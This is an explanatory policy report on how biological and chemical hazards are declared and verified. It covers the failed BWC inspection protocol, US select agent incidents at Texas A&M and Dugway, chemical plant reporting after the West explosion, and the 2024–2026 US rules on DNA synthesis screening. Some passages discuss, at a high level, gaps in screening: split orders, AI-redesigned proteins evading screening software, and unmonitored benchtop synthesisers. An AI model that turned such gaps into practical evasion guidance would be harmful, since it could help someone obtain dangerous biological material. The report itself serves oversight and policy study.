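From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have made the voluntary forms compulsory. States would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. Inspectors would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and could have investigated suspected violations elsewhere. The talks collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced in July 2001 that the United States rejected the text and did not think further drafting could save it.

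The United States argued that the visits would not catch cheats. Nuclear and chemical inspectors look for material that takes effort to accumulate, but bacteria multiply. If a bacterium divides every half hour, one cell becomes about a billion in 15 hours. A scientist could take a speck from a legitimate freezer and grow a large batch elsewhere, and the freezer's inventory would still balance. After a thorough cleaning, the fermenter could go back to making vaccine. American officials feared that a visit that found nothing would give false reassurance.

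They also argued that the visits would put trade and defence secrets at risk. A drug company may have spent years developing a microbe that produces more of a medicine. Anyone who obtained a few cells could grow the microbe and sequence its whole genome, which would reveal much more than a trace of a chemical product would. The Pentagon worried that visitors would learn where American defences against biological weapons were weak.

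Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, replied that nobody had promised certainty, but that visits would force a cheat to maintain a cover story in front of specialists and make its staff, records and equipment fit that story. They said managed access would protect secrets, as it already did in chemical plants, and inspectors would not have to take samples. Britain and several other countries had run practice visits at biological facilities and found that hosts could protect confidential information. But these were friendly exercises, and a hostile government might send visitors with other aims. Critics of the American position also pointed out that American negotiators, who now complained that the visits were too weak, had themselves pushed to weaken them.

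In September 2001 the press revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to learn whether anyone would notice. The factory made harmless relatives of anthrax. It showed how easily such a plant could escape attention, as Washington had argued. But the United States had apparently left it out of its yearly forms, which showed why other countries might not want to rely on forms alone.

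Iraq provided evidence that inspectors can find a biological weapons programme. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors learned that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria in laboratories. Its hospitals needed only a small fraction of that amount. The inspectors could not count the bacteria themselves, so they compared the medium Iraq had imported with what it could account for, and some 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents and, after a senior official defected that August, that it had put them in weapons. But this took the inspectors four years, and they had powers that were imposed after a military defeat and went far beyond anything in the protocol.

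The American case against the protocol was strongest on random visits to declared sites, which would have had little chance of finding a hidden laboratory. But it does not justify having no inspectors, because the United States accepts visits to chemical plants, which can't prove that a country has no chemical weapons either. The protocol's power to investigate a suspicious outbreak or a named site would have been more useful than random visits if members had been willing to use it, but the history of challenge inspections gives reason to doubt they would have been.

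### The working group in late 2026

The treaty's members did not formally return to verification until their review conference in 2022, which created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group works by consensus, so any member can block the result. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, writes in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that most delegations in the latest round broadly supported the draft report, but Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. At the August session the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification measures. Russia wanted the group to consider its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad.

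The draft would set up advisory bodies on science and on international cooperation, and an open-ended working group to continue discussing compliance and verification, but it would not create inspections. Guthrie's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that delegations had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text by the end of August, either formally or in informal talks. That figure slightly overstates the progress, because agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails.

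The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask privately whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could support investigations of alleged attacks. Such investigations would begin only after an attack, so they could not replace checks on what states declare. Even if the group agrees in December, members will still have to negotiate what verification would involve, and the yearly forms will remain unchecked in the meantime.

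## What did reporting laws for pathogen laboratories and chemical plants catch and miss?

The United States rejected inspectors for the biological treaty, but it inspects pathogen laboratories at home. A 1996 law regulated shipments of dangerous pathogens between laboratories. A 2002 law extended registration to every laboratory that holds such a pathogen, even if it ships none, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

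### How the Select Agent Program works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent tells the programme which agents it will hold, who will handle them, in which rooms and why. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew every three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. At the end of 2024, 230 laboratories and other organisations were registered, and 8,902 people were approved for access.

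A laboratory also needs approval before it sends a select agent elsewhere or imports one. In 2024 the programme approved 231 transfers, and laboratories completed 188. Transfers are fairly easy to check because the programme knows about each one in advance and can ask both the sender and the recipient about it, but it cannot check accidents this way.

Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately and file a written form within seven days. A loss is a failure to account for material. A release exposes a worker or lets the agent past the main containment barriers. Fines can reach $250,000 per violation for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, and CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* also lists prison terms of up to five years. The programme can also suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, which stops the research.

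The newest annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program, released in September 2025, covers 2024:

| Type | Reports in 2024 | What the follow-up found |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0 | Nothing to follow up |
| Loss | 9 | One laboratory recovered the material; the other eight had record-keeping problems |
| Release | 273 | 231 involved exposure of workers, 42 posed little or no risk, and nobody fell ill |

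Follow-up confirmed no thefts and accounted for all missing material, but confirmed 231 exposures. Unregistered laboratories sent 190 of the 273 release reports. Staff at a hospital laboratory, for example, may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and only later identify a select agent in it.

The programme treats the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most registered laboratories follow the rules, but this evidence is weak because a laboratory that hides its accidents also adds nothing to the count. Earlier figures suggest how much the count depends on willingness to report. The federal health and agriculture departments received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and December 2006, or about 21 a year. In 2024 the programme received 282. Laboratories are unlikely to have become 13 times as accident-prone, so much of the rise probably comes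 from fuller reporting, especially by hospitals. During the earlier period, one university also left several infections unreported.

### The infections at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that sprayed *Brucella* bacteria into a chamber. She usually worked with tuberculosis and was neither approved nor trained to handle *Brucella*. Her safety glasses did not fit tightly, and investigators concluded that the bacteria entered through her eyes as she cleaned the chamber. According to GAO, CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later, before she knew she was infected, and noticed nothing. Elsewhere in its testimony, GAO dates that inspection to April. A doctor first diagnosed her with flu, but a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April.

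The Code of Federal Regulations (2005), then in force, required immediate notice "upon discovery" of a release that exposed a worker, but the university did not give it. In November 2006 GAO staff met all the key officials who knew about the university's incidents and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. They disclosed no exposures. The biosafety officer later gave GAO an investigation report dated June 2006 that discussed events from 2007, and the university never explained the discrepancy.

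The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, exposed the infection by requesting the university's records under the Texas public information law. The documents arrived in April 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The Dallas Morning News (2007) wrote that the university reported the *Brucella* case about a year after the infection. In June the group obtained more records, which showed that three other workers had tested positive for Q fever, also caused by a select agent. A hospital had phoned the university's biosafety officer with those results on 3 April 2006, according to the Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*.

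The CDC then investigated much more closely and found unapproved experiments and missing vials and animals that the university had also failed to report. It suspended the university's select agent research in the summer of 2007. In February 2008 the university announced that it would pay $1 million, which Katsnelson called unprecedented in *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. A Missouri company had settled a select agent case for $25,000 the year before. The university denied liability, as did everyone else whose settlement is listed in *Select Agents and Toxins*, a record kept by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

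Officials clearly concealed the *Brucella* infection, but it is less clear whether they concealed Q fever infections. The evidence was raised antibody levels in the workers' blood, which show that someone has been exposed to the bacterium but not when or where. One worker had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and another claimed to have caught it years earlier. The CDC still believed the exposures had happened at Texas A&M. The university then decided to count an exposure only once symptoms appeared, and stopped reporting antibody results alone. Only about half of people infected with Q fever develop symptoms, so that definition would miss the rest. It would also make blood tests less useful for safety, and a laboratory that never tests its staff has even less to report. CDC officials agreed that "exposure" needed a clear definition and said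 they were drafting guidance.

GAO concluded that oversight relied too much on laboratories policing themselves. It listed bad publicity and the loss of research funding as reasons for not reporting, and suggested learning from aviation, where investigators analyse mistakes without attributing them to one person. Anonymity might well encourage a technician who fears blame to report, but it would have less effect on university managers who want to protect a research programme, because regulators must still know which laboratory to inspect.

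The discovery also depended on Texas A&M being a public university. Companies and private non-profit organisations make up 22 percent of registered entities, and public-records laws generally do not let outsiders obtain their files. Their staff can use the government's confidential hotlines, but the hotlines have received no more than five reports a year since 2015.

The same accident might not be reportable now, because three *Brucella* species came off the select agent list in January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). In 2024 these species accounted for 240 of the 1,391 select agent identifications that laboratories reported to the CDC. Reported releases may therefore fall even if no laboratory becomes safer.

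### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland found living anthrax spores in vials that were supposed to contain dead ones. The vials came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that killed spores with gamma radiation and sent them to other laboratories for research. Dugway had made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors since 2004, according to GAO. The shipments went to all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Nobody fell ill, but 31 laboratory workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

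The select agent rules do not treat properly killed spores as a select agent. Dugway therefore believed it needed no approval for the transfers and had no release to report. The recipients had no reason to take full precautions. An honest laboratory with a perfectly kept inventory could have made the same mistake, because the inventory would have listed the spores as dead.

Dugway tested its batches for living spores after irradiation, but a test on a small sample easily misses a few. If ten living spores remain in a batch and the laboratory tests 5 percent of the liquid, the sample will contain none of them, and the batch will pass, about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). When the Pentagon retested 33 of the supposedly dead batches at Dugway, 17 grew live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea.

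Inside Defense reported that a Pentagon review found staff appeared to have followed their own procedures correctly, but that the procedures for radiation doses, testing and preventing contamination were deficient. The laboratory was partly to blame for not knowing this. PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* says a later Army report blamed a former commander for complacency and for playing down earlier incidents. The Defense Department's inspector general found that some department laboratories had used unvalidated methods, and that inspections had been irregular or absent.

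The programme was also poorly equipped to learn from such errors. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined cases from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely. The programme had identified 10 cases and GAO found 11 more, so the programme had missed more than half of the known cases. GAO noted that the true total was unknown because the reporting form had no question about this kind of failure.

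In response to GAO's recommendations, the health and agriculture departments in 2017 defined what counts as killing a pathogen and as a validated method, and issued guidance on testing. In November 2017 the programme also added "inactivation failure" to its form. The new category helps officials spot patterns, but a laboratory can tick it only after someone has found a living spore. Better tests matter more because they let the laboratory find live spores before the vial leaves the building.

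GAO also criticised how the programme treated government laboratories. The programme had referred some laboratories to investigators for failing to kill pathogens completely, but it did not refer two such incidents in 2014 at the health department, to which the CDC belongs. In a follow-up report, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), GAO warned that letting agencies oversee their own laboratories could create conflicts of interest. The programme adopted written criteria for referrals in September 2017. These make uneven treatment easier to spot, but the CDC still helps to run the programme.

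Laboratories can also find unrecorded select agents, such as an old vial at the back of a freezer. The programme told the FBI of two discoveries in 2024 of material that was outside registered space or not listed in the inventory. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture have proposed a separate form for unregistered finds, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. Laboratories had been reporting them on the form for thefts, losses and releases, which does not suit discoveries.

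### How chemical plants reported to Homeland Security

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, were meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants that held them. The Department of Homeland Security listed more than 300 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. The threshold for solid ammonium nitrate fertilizer, which bombers have used, was 2,000 pounds. A plant that reached a threshold had 60 days to report what it held, how much and where, in an online questionnaire called a Top-Screen.

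The department used the answers to decide whether the plant was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous. The plant then assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan covering measures such as fences, alarms and background checks. Inspectors visited before the department approved the plan, and returned later to check whether the plant was following it. Most plants that filed a Top-Screen were not high-risk and had no further duties unless their chemicals changed. Waterworks, many port facilities and some other sites were exempt.

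A wrong answer on the questionnaire could put a plant in the wrong tier or keep it out of the programme. One question asked how far a cloud of toxic gas could travel and still cause serious harm. GAO estimated in 2015 that more than 2,700 plants, about 44 percent of those with such a hazard, had given the wrong distance. The department later redesigned the questionnaire to collect the underlying facts and calculate the distance from them. This should make the answers more accurate, because a plant manager is more likely to know the size of a tank than how gas spreads.

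The department was also slow to act on the reports it received. In 2013 GAO estimated that the department could take another seven to nine years to review its backlog of about 3,100 security plans. The department later simplified its reviews and cleared the backlog.

### The explosion at West

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at a fertilizer depot in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later the ammonium nitrate inside exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them firefighters and other emergency responders, and injuring more than 260.

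The company had told the Texas health department that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, 270 times the federal threshold. It reported this under a 1986 law meant to inform state officials and local emergency services about hazardous chemicals. It had never filed a Top-Screen, and Homeland Security did not know that the depot held the chemical. Texas did not have to pass the report on, and Homeland Security did not routinely ask states for their lists.

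The company at West probably wasn't trying to hide its stock, since it declared 270 tons of it to the state. It may not have known about the federal rule. The government needed only to compare two of its own lists to find the omission. A larger fine might have persuaded Texas A&M to report its infections, and a better test would have revealed the living spores at Dugway.

President Obama ordered federal agencies in August 2013 to share more information about chemical plants, and Homeland Security began to compare its records with those of states and the Environmental Protection Agency. The lists were hard to match because they used different thresholds and often recorded the same plant under different names. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that about 1,300 sites had declared ammonium nitrate to Homeland Security, but that nobody knew how many sites held it nationwide.

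Even so, a Top-Screen might not have prevented the explosion. The federal programme dealt with theft and attack, so its inspectors would have looked at locks and stock records. The fire safety problem was that the depot kept the fertilizer in wooden bins inside a wooden building. The federal firearms and explosives bureau announced in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately, in which case better security might have helped. Others dispute that finding, and the Chemical Safety Board's investigation did not establish the cause. The report the company did file could most directly have saved the firefighters, if someone had used it to train them for an ammonium nitrate fire.

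### The lapse of July 2023

Congress had only ever authorised the chemical programme temporarily. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the authority expired on 28 July. About 3,200 plants were then in the high-risk tiers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that ran the programme, could no longer require Top-Screens, inspect plants or check their workers against the government's list of suspected terrorists. It had been making about 160 inspections a month, and said more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap.

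Two years later Congress had still not renewed the programme. Without a new law, a plant that buys a truckload of ammonium nitrate has no duty to tell Homeland Security, though it may have to tell its state. The agency offers free security advice to any plant that asks, but careless plants are the least likely to ask. The agency's list of high-risk sites dates from July 2023 and becomes less accurate each time a plant opens, closes or changes what it stores.

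## How does gene synthesis screening work, and who must report a suspicious order?

A researcher who wants a select agent from another laboratory needs federal approval for the transfer, but a skilled team can now build some viruses from their published genetic sequences. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and written as the letters A, C, G and T. Customers can upload a sequence as a text file to a company that makes the DNA and posts it to them.

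In gene synthesis screening, a supplier checks the order and the customer before shipping. Screening has mostly been voluntary or a condition of public funding. In late 2026, no federal law required American suppliers to screen every order or report suspicious ones. The select agent rules cover DNA that can by itself produce certain listed viruses, so a supplier could break the law by sending such DNA to an unregistered laboratory, but the rules don't require suppliers to check what their other customers are buying.

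### One order, step by step

Suppose a university group orders a gene 1,500 letters long. The supplier uses a program called a screener to compare the gene with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA that contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the US rules of 2024 required the database to cover select agents and the organisms and toxins under export control.

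The screener examines the gene in overlapping stretches of a fixed length, called windows. In its guidance, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told suppliers to check every 200-letter window, and a 1,500-letter gene contains 1,301 of them. A match in any window flags the order. An order of 150 letters is shorter than one window and might not be checked, which is one reason the US government has since moved to 50-letter windows.

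A human reviewer examines each flagged order to decide whether the matching sequence is dangerous. Dangerous bacteria share many genes with harmless relatives, and a gene for digesting sugar is no more dangerous when it comes from the anthrax bacterium than when it comes from a harmless one. The 2024 rules let suppliers treat such genes as "exempted sequences" and skip the customer check.

If the match matters, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. A vaccine group has a good reason to order part of the virus it studies, and a registered pathogen laboratory can show its certificate. A buyer with no institution and no explanation is harder to clear. The supplier then ships the DNA or refuses the order, and keeps a record either way. If it still has doubts, it should report the order to the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States. The report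 matters even when no DNA has shipped, because the buyer can try another supplier.

### False alarms, split orders and benchtop machines

Most alarms will be false because malicious orders are rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which two are malicious, and the screener catches both but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers face about 10,000 false alarms, or 5,000 for each real one. If each review costs $100, the suppliers spend about $1 million a year to find the two malicious orders.

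Shortening the window from 200 letters to 50 tends to add false alarms, because related organisms inherit the same genes, and a short stretch is more likely than a long one to be identical in a pathogen and its harmless relative. Coincidence is not the cause, since there are about 10^30 possible sequences of 50 letters.

A buyer might also split a dangerous sequence into pieces that look harmless separately. In November 2026 Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* described a program from Ben-Gurion University that checks an order as a whole, estimating how hard it would be to join the pieces into a known toxin gene. On the study's test data, it caught every disguised sequence and raised no false alarms. It will probably be less accurate for suppliers, who handle a much messier mix of orders than any test set. A supplier that runs the program on its own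 orders also can't see what the same customer has bought elsewhere.

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory print short pieces of DNA itself. The manufacturer can check the buyer when it sells the machine, but after that no supplier sees the sequences unless the machine sends each job to a screener first. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), they write that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They also warn that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces.

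### Two tests of screening

In 2024 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a test of the whole process, from the software to the shipping decision. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The count alone does not show why, since the software may have missed the match at some suppliers, while at others a reviewer may have seen it and accepted the customer. American law allowed suppliers to ship such fragments, so a shipment did not necessarily break any rule.

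Still, only two of the 38 suppliers stopped the order. Monrad and colleagues have set a 2030 target for 90 percent of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests like this one.

Test orders can also show whether suppliers report every suspicious order, because the tester knows which orders should have looked suspicious. If the tester places 40 such orders and the authorities receive reports of only 10, the suppliers missed or withheld the other 30.

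Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues tested only the screening software, in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants on a computer. The redesigns aim to change a protein's sequence while keeping its function, so software that looks for resemblance to known threats may miss them. The researchers ran the variants through four screening programs, and the weakest missed more than three-quarters of them. After the developers updated their software, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the variants that the researchers thought most likely to work.

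These two figures can't be compared directly, because the first covers one program and all the variants, while the second is an average for only the most likely variants. As Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, the researchers made none of the proteins, so they did not show that any variant would be dangerous. The developers had released their fixes before the paper appeared, which is about the best outcome such a test can have. But the programs needed fixing only because AI design tools had improved, and those tools are still improving, so a supplier that passed a test last year may fail one now even if it has changed nothing.

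### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

The American rules began with the industry. In 2009, suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for screening sequences and customers, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. This makes it harder for a buyer to shop around for a lax supplier. Members have most of the world market (Wheeler et al., 2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but a malicious buyer could still order from a supplier outside the group.

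The US health department published voluntary guidance for double-stranded DNA, first as a draft in November 2009 and then in final form in 2010. A 2023 revision, also voluntary, extended the guidance to more people. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, explains that both suppliers and customers should verify anyone they pass a sequence of concern to and keep records of the transfer. This addresses the risk that a respectable buyer gives the DNA to someone the supplier never checked. Under the revision, makers of benchtop machines should also identify dangerous sequences before the machine makes them.

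In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which applied through federal research funding. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from companies that followed the Framework. A second stage, due on 13 October 2026, would shorten the screening window from 200 letters to 50 and extend screening to sequences known to cause harm, even if they came from no listed organism. Suppliers would also have to look for short pieces that fit together.

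### What does a self-attestation prove?

A company could show that it followed the 2024 Framework simply by stating that it did. The Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies* explains that a company could post the statement on a public website, or give it to the customer and the agency that funded the work. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is one example. In three sentences, the company notes the rule for federally funded buyers, "self-attests to complying", and agrees to update the statement if anything changes. It doesn't name its screening software or say how many orders it has flagged, refused or reported.

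That statement may well be true, but a careless supplier could post the same three sentences, and a customer couldn't tell the two companies apart from their websites. A self-attestation is unverified, so it proves only that the company was willing to make the claim. Even an honest supplier may believe that its software works, as the four developers in Wittmann's study presumably did, and not know what it misses.

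The statement still has some value. Someone at the company has to read the requirements before signing, and if the statement proves false, the customer or the funding agency has a specific claim to cite against the company.

However, publishing the statements also reveals which suppliers don't attest. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to preserve enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which supplier might let an order through. But outsiders can check less when suppliers disclose less, so this approach works only if a government tests the suppliers in private.

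### The order of May 2025 and its replacement

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the Framework's first stage was due, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. The order directed OSTP to revise or replace the Framework within 90 days, and was meant to extend screening to research without federal funding. No replacement appeared for 18 months.

Specialists disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues write that the order cancelled the funding requirement, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the old Framework as in force until OSTP revised it. On 2 October 2026, Ram told lawyers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers faced the second stage in 11 days and that the promised guidance had not come out.

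On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for wider screening, describes the policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The government will phase the policy in, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

| | 2024 Framework | November 2026 policy |
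|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Researchers with federal life-science funding | The same group |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Certification; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies screeners and tests suppliers |
| Screening threshold | 200 letters, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 letters |
| Who reports | The supplier | The screener reports flagged orders; the supplier reports concerns it cannot resolve |
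| Records | Three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | The manufacturer checks the buyer and, from October 2026, the sequences | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use |

NIST's tests can verify whether screening works because NIST will know which of its test sequences should be flagged. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. But he adds that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST can't afford to run many tests, it could end up certifying companies based mainly on their own claims about their screening.

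The policy also has both the screener and the supplier report the same order. When the screener reports directly to the FBI, a supplier can no longer hide a flagged order to protect a good customer. The FBI can also compare the two sets of reports and ask why a supplier never followed up a flag. But screeners would send the FBI many reports, about 10,000 a year in the example above, of which two would be about malicious buyers. NIST still has to standardise the timelines and procedures, and much depends on whether the screener reports every match or only those that remain after some filtering.

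Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise their researchers' purchases. These penalties don't affect buyers who don't seek federal funding. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. Many suppliers will probably screen all customers because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen.

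Older benchtop machines are another gap. As 王 reports, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new machines and encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones.

### The bill and the open letter of 2026

Only Congress can extend the duty to every supplier in the country. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, supports. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. A Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August.

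On 3 June a broad group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The full text, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), is fairly cautious about AI. The signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and argue that biosecurity justified screening long before AI models could help anyone in a laboratory.

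Despite agreement among so many people who usually disagree, both bills were still pending on 12 November 2026, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Does any country require screening by law?

The United States has no law that places a general duty on suppliers to screen orders. In that sense, campaigners for screening were right about the United States when they claimed, as they often did in 2026, that no country required it by law. California has had a statute on buyers since 2022. It requires the California State University to write guidance on purchasing from suppliers that take precautions, but only asks the University of California to do the same. A newer California bill, AB 1864, would impose duties on suppliers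 like those in the Senate bill, according to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (July 2026).

The claim also holds for Britain, which issued guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. New Zealand was considering legislation in 2025. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would oblige suppliers to screen, but it would not take effect unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it.

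China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers of listed biological agents and equipment to register their purchases so that officials can trace them, and bars private individuals from buying these items. The law might cover some synthetic DNA, but it does not require suppliers to compare each order with a database. This matters because about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count.

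The claim therefore holds for the United States and Britain, and for China on a strict definition of screening, but it is much harder to establish for every country. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the subject. Even under an American law, a buyer could order from one of those suppliers, though the parcel would still have to cross a border.

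### Who pays, and who sees the orders?

Gammack, who works for a synthetic DNA supplier, calls the present arrangement largely an "honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the order. In the example of a million orders, the reviews cost an average of only $1 per order. But the expense and delay are concentrated on the flagged orders, and a scientist who has waited a week may try another company next time. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* points out that suppliers bear the costs while society as a whole gets the security. Even suppliers that see the value of screening may therefore do too little of it.

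A mandate would remove the advantage of skipping screening, which explains why major American suppliers have asked for one. They also have a commercial interest, because a large company that already screens would pay little more under a new law, while a small rival would have to buy software and hire reviewers. That is a reason to keep compliance cheap, for instance with free screening software, but it doesn't make the large companies wrong to ask for a mandate.

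Customers worry about confidentiality. A drug company's order may reveal which protein it is working on years before it files a patent, and under the new policy a screener may send a flagged order to the FBI without asking the customer. Keeping records longer adds to the risk, because a thief who broke into a supplier's files could find eight years of its customers' research. SecureDNA, a free screening service, reduces the risk by comparing orders in encrypted form, so it can find a match without reading the sequence. But a human reviewer still needs to see the order to resolve an alarm.

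The signatories of the open letter want suppliers to record all orders, including those that raise no concern on their own, so that investigators can trace a threat back to its source. They add that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse". This is plausible for a buyer who fears prison, but less so for one who expects to die in the attack. Tracing also starts only after someone has found the pathogen.

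A central record of orders from all suppliers could reveal a dangerous sequence that a buyer had split among several of them. But it would also put the research plans of much of the biotechnology industry in one place, where a single theft or misuse by officials would expose them all. The November policy leaves the records with the suppliers. Investigators could search them one company at a time after an attack, but nobody would notice a split order beforehand unless the suppliers shared a screener that compared orders across companies.

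## Which institutional conditions separate trusted reports from untrusted ones?

The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA gives American officials some tools that older regimes already had, such as independent tests and a second source of reports. The table compares six regimes on seven conditions that might make a report believable. The DNA row describes the policy as written, although the government is still phasing it in.

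| Regime | Legal force | Something countable | Evidence independent of the reporter | Right of access | Protection of secrets | Recipient's expertise | Consequence of a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material (IAEA) | Treaty | Yes, by weight | Inspectors' measurements, seals, cameras, satellite images | Declared sites; more under the additional protocol | The host may shield secrets during visits | High, with its own laboratory | Referral to the Security Council |
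| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Treaty | Yes, but often only in ranges | Inspections, samples, trade figures | Declared sites; anywhere by challenge inspection, never used | Managed access, confidentiality policy | High | Loss of voting rights, referral |
| Biological weapons forms | Political promise | Laboratories, but not organisms | None within the regime | None | Each state chooses what to write | A few staff with no mandate to check | None |
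| US pathogen laboratories | Federal law | Vials, but not the organisms in them | Inspections, transfer records from both ends | Unannounced visits | Private laboratories' files mostly closed to the public | High, with blind spots | Fines, prison, loss of registration |
| US chemical plants | Federal law until July 2023 | Yes, by weight | Inspections; state lists, not routinely compared before 2013 | High-risk plants | Security details closed to the public | Mixed, with long backlogs | Fines, possible closure |
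| US synthetic DNA | Condition of federal grants | Orders and sequences | NIST tests, the screener's own reports | Tests of suppliers; no general right of inspection | Records stay with suppliers; flagged orders go to the FBI | Depends on NIST's funding | Researchers can lose grants |

### Independent evidence and someone to compare it

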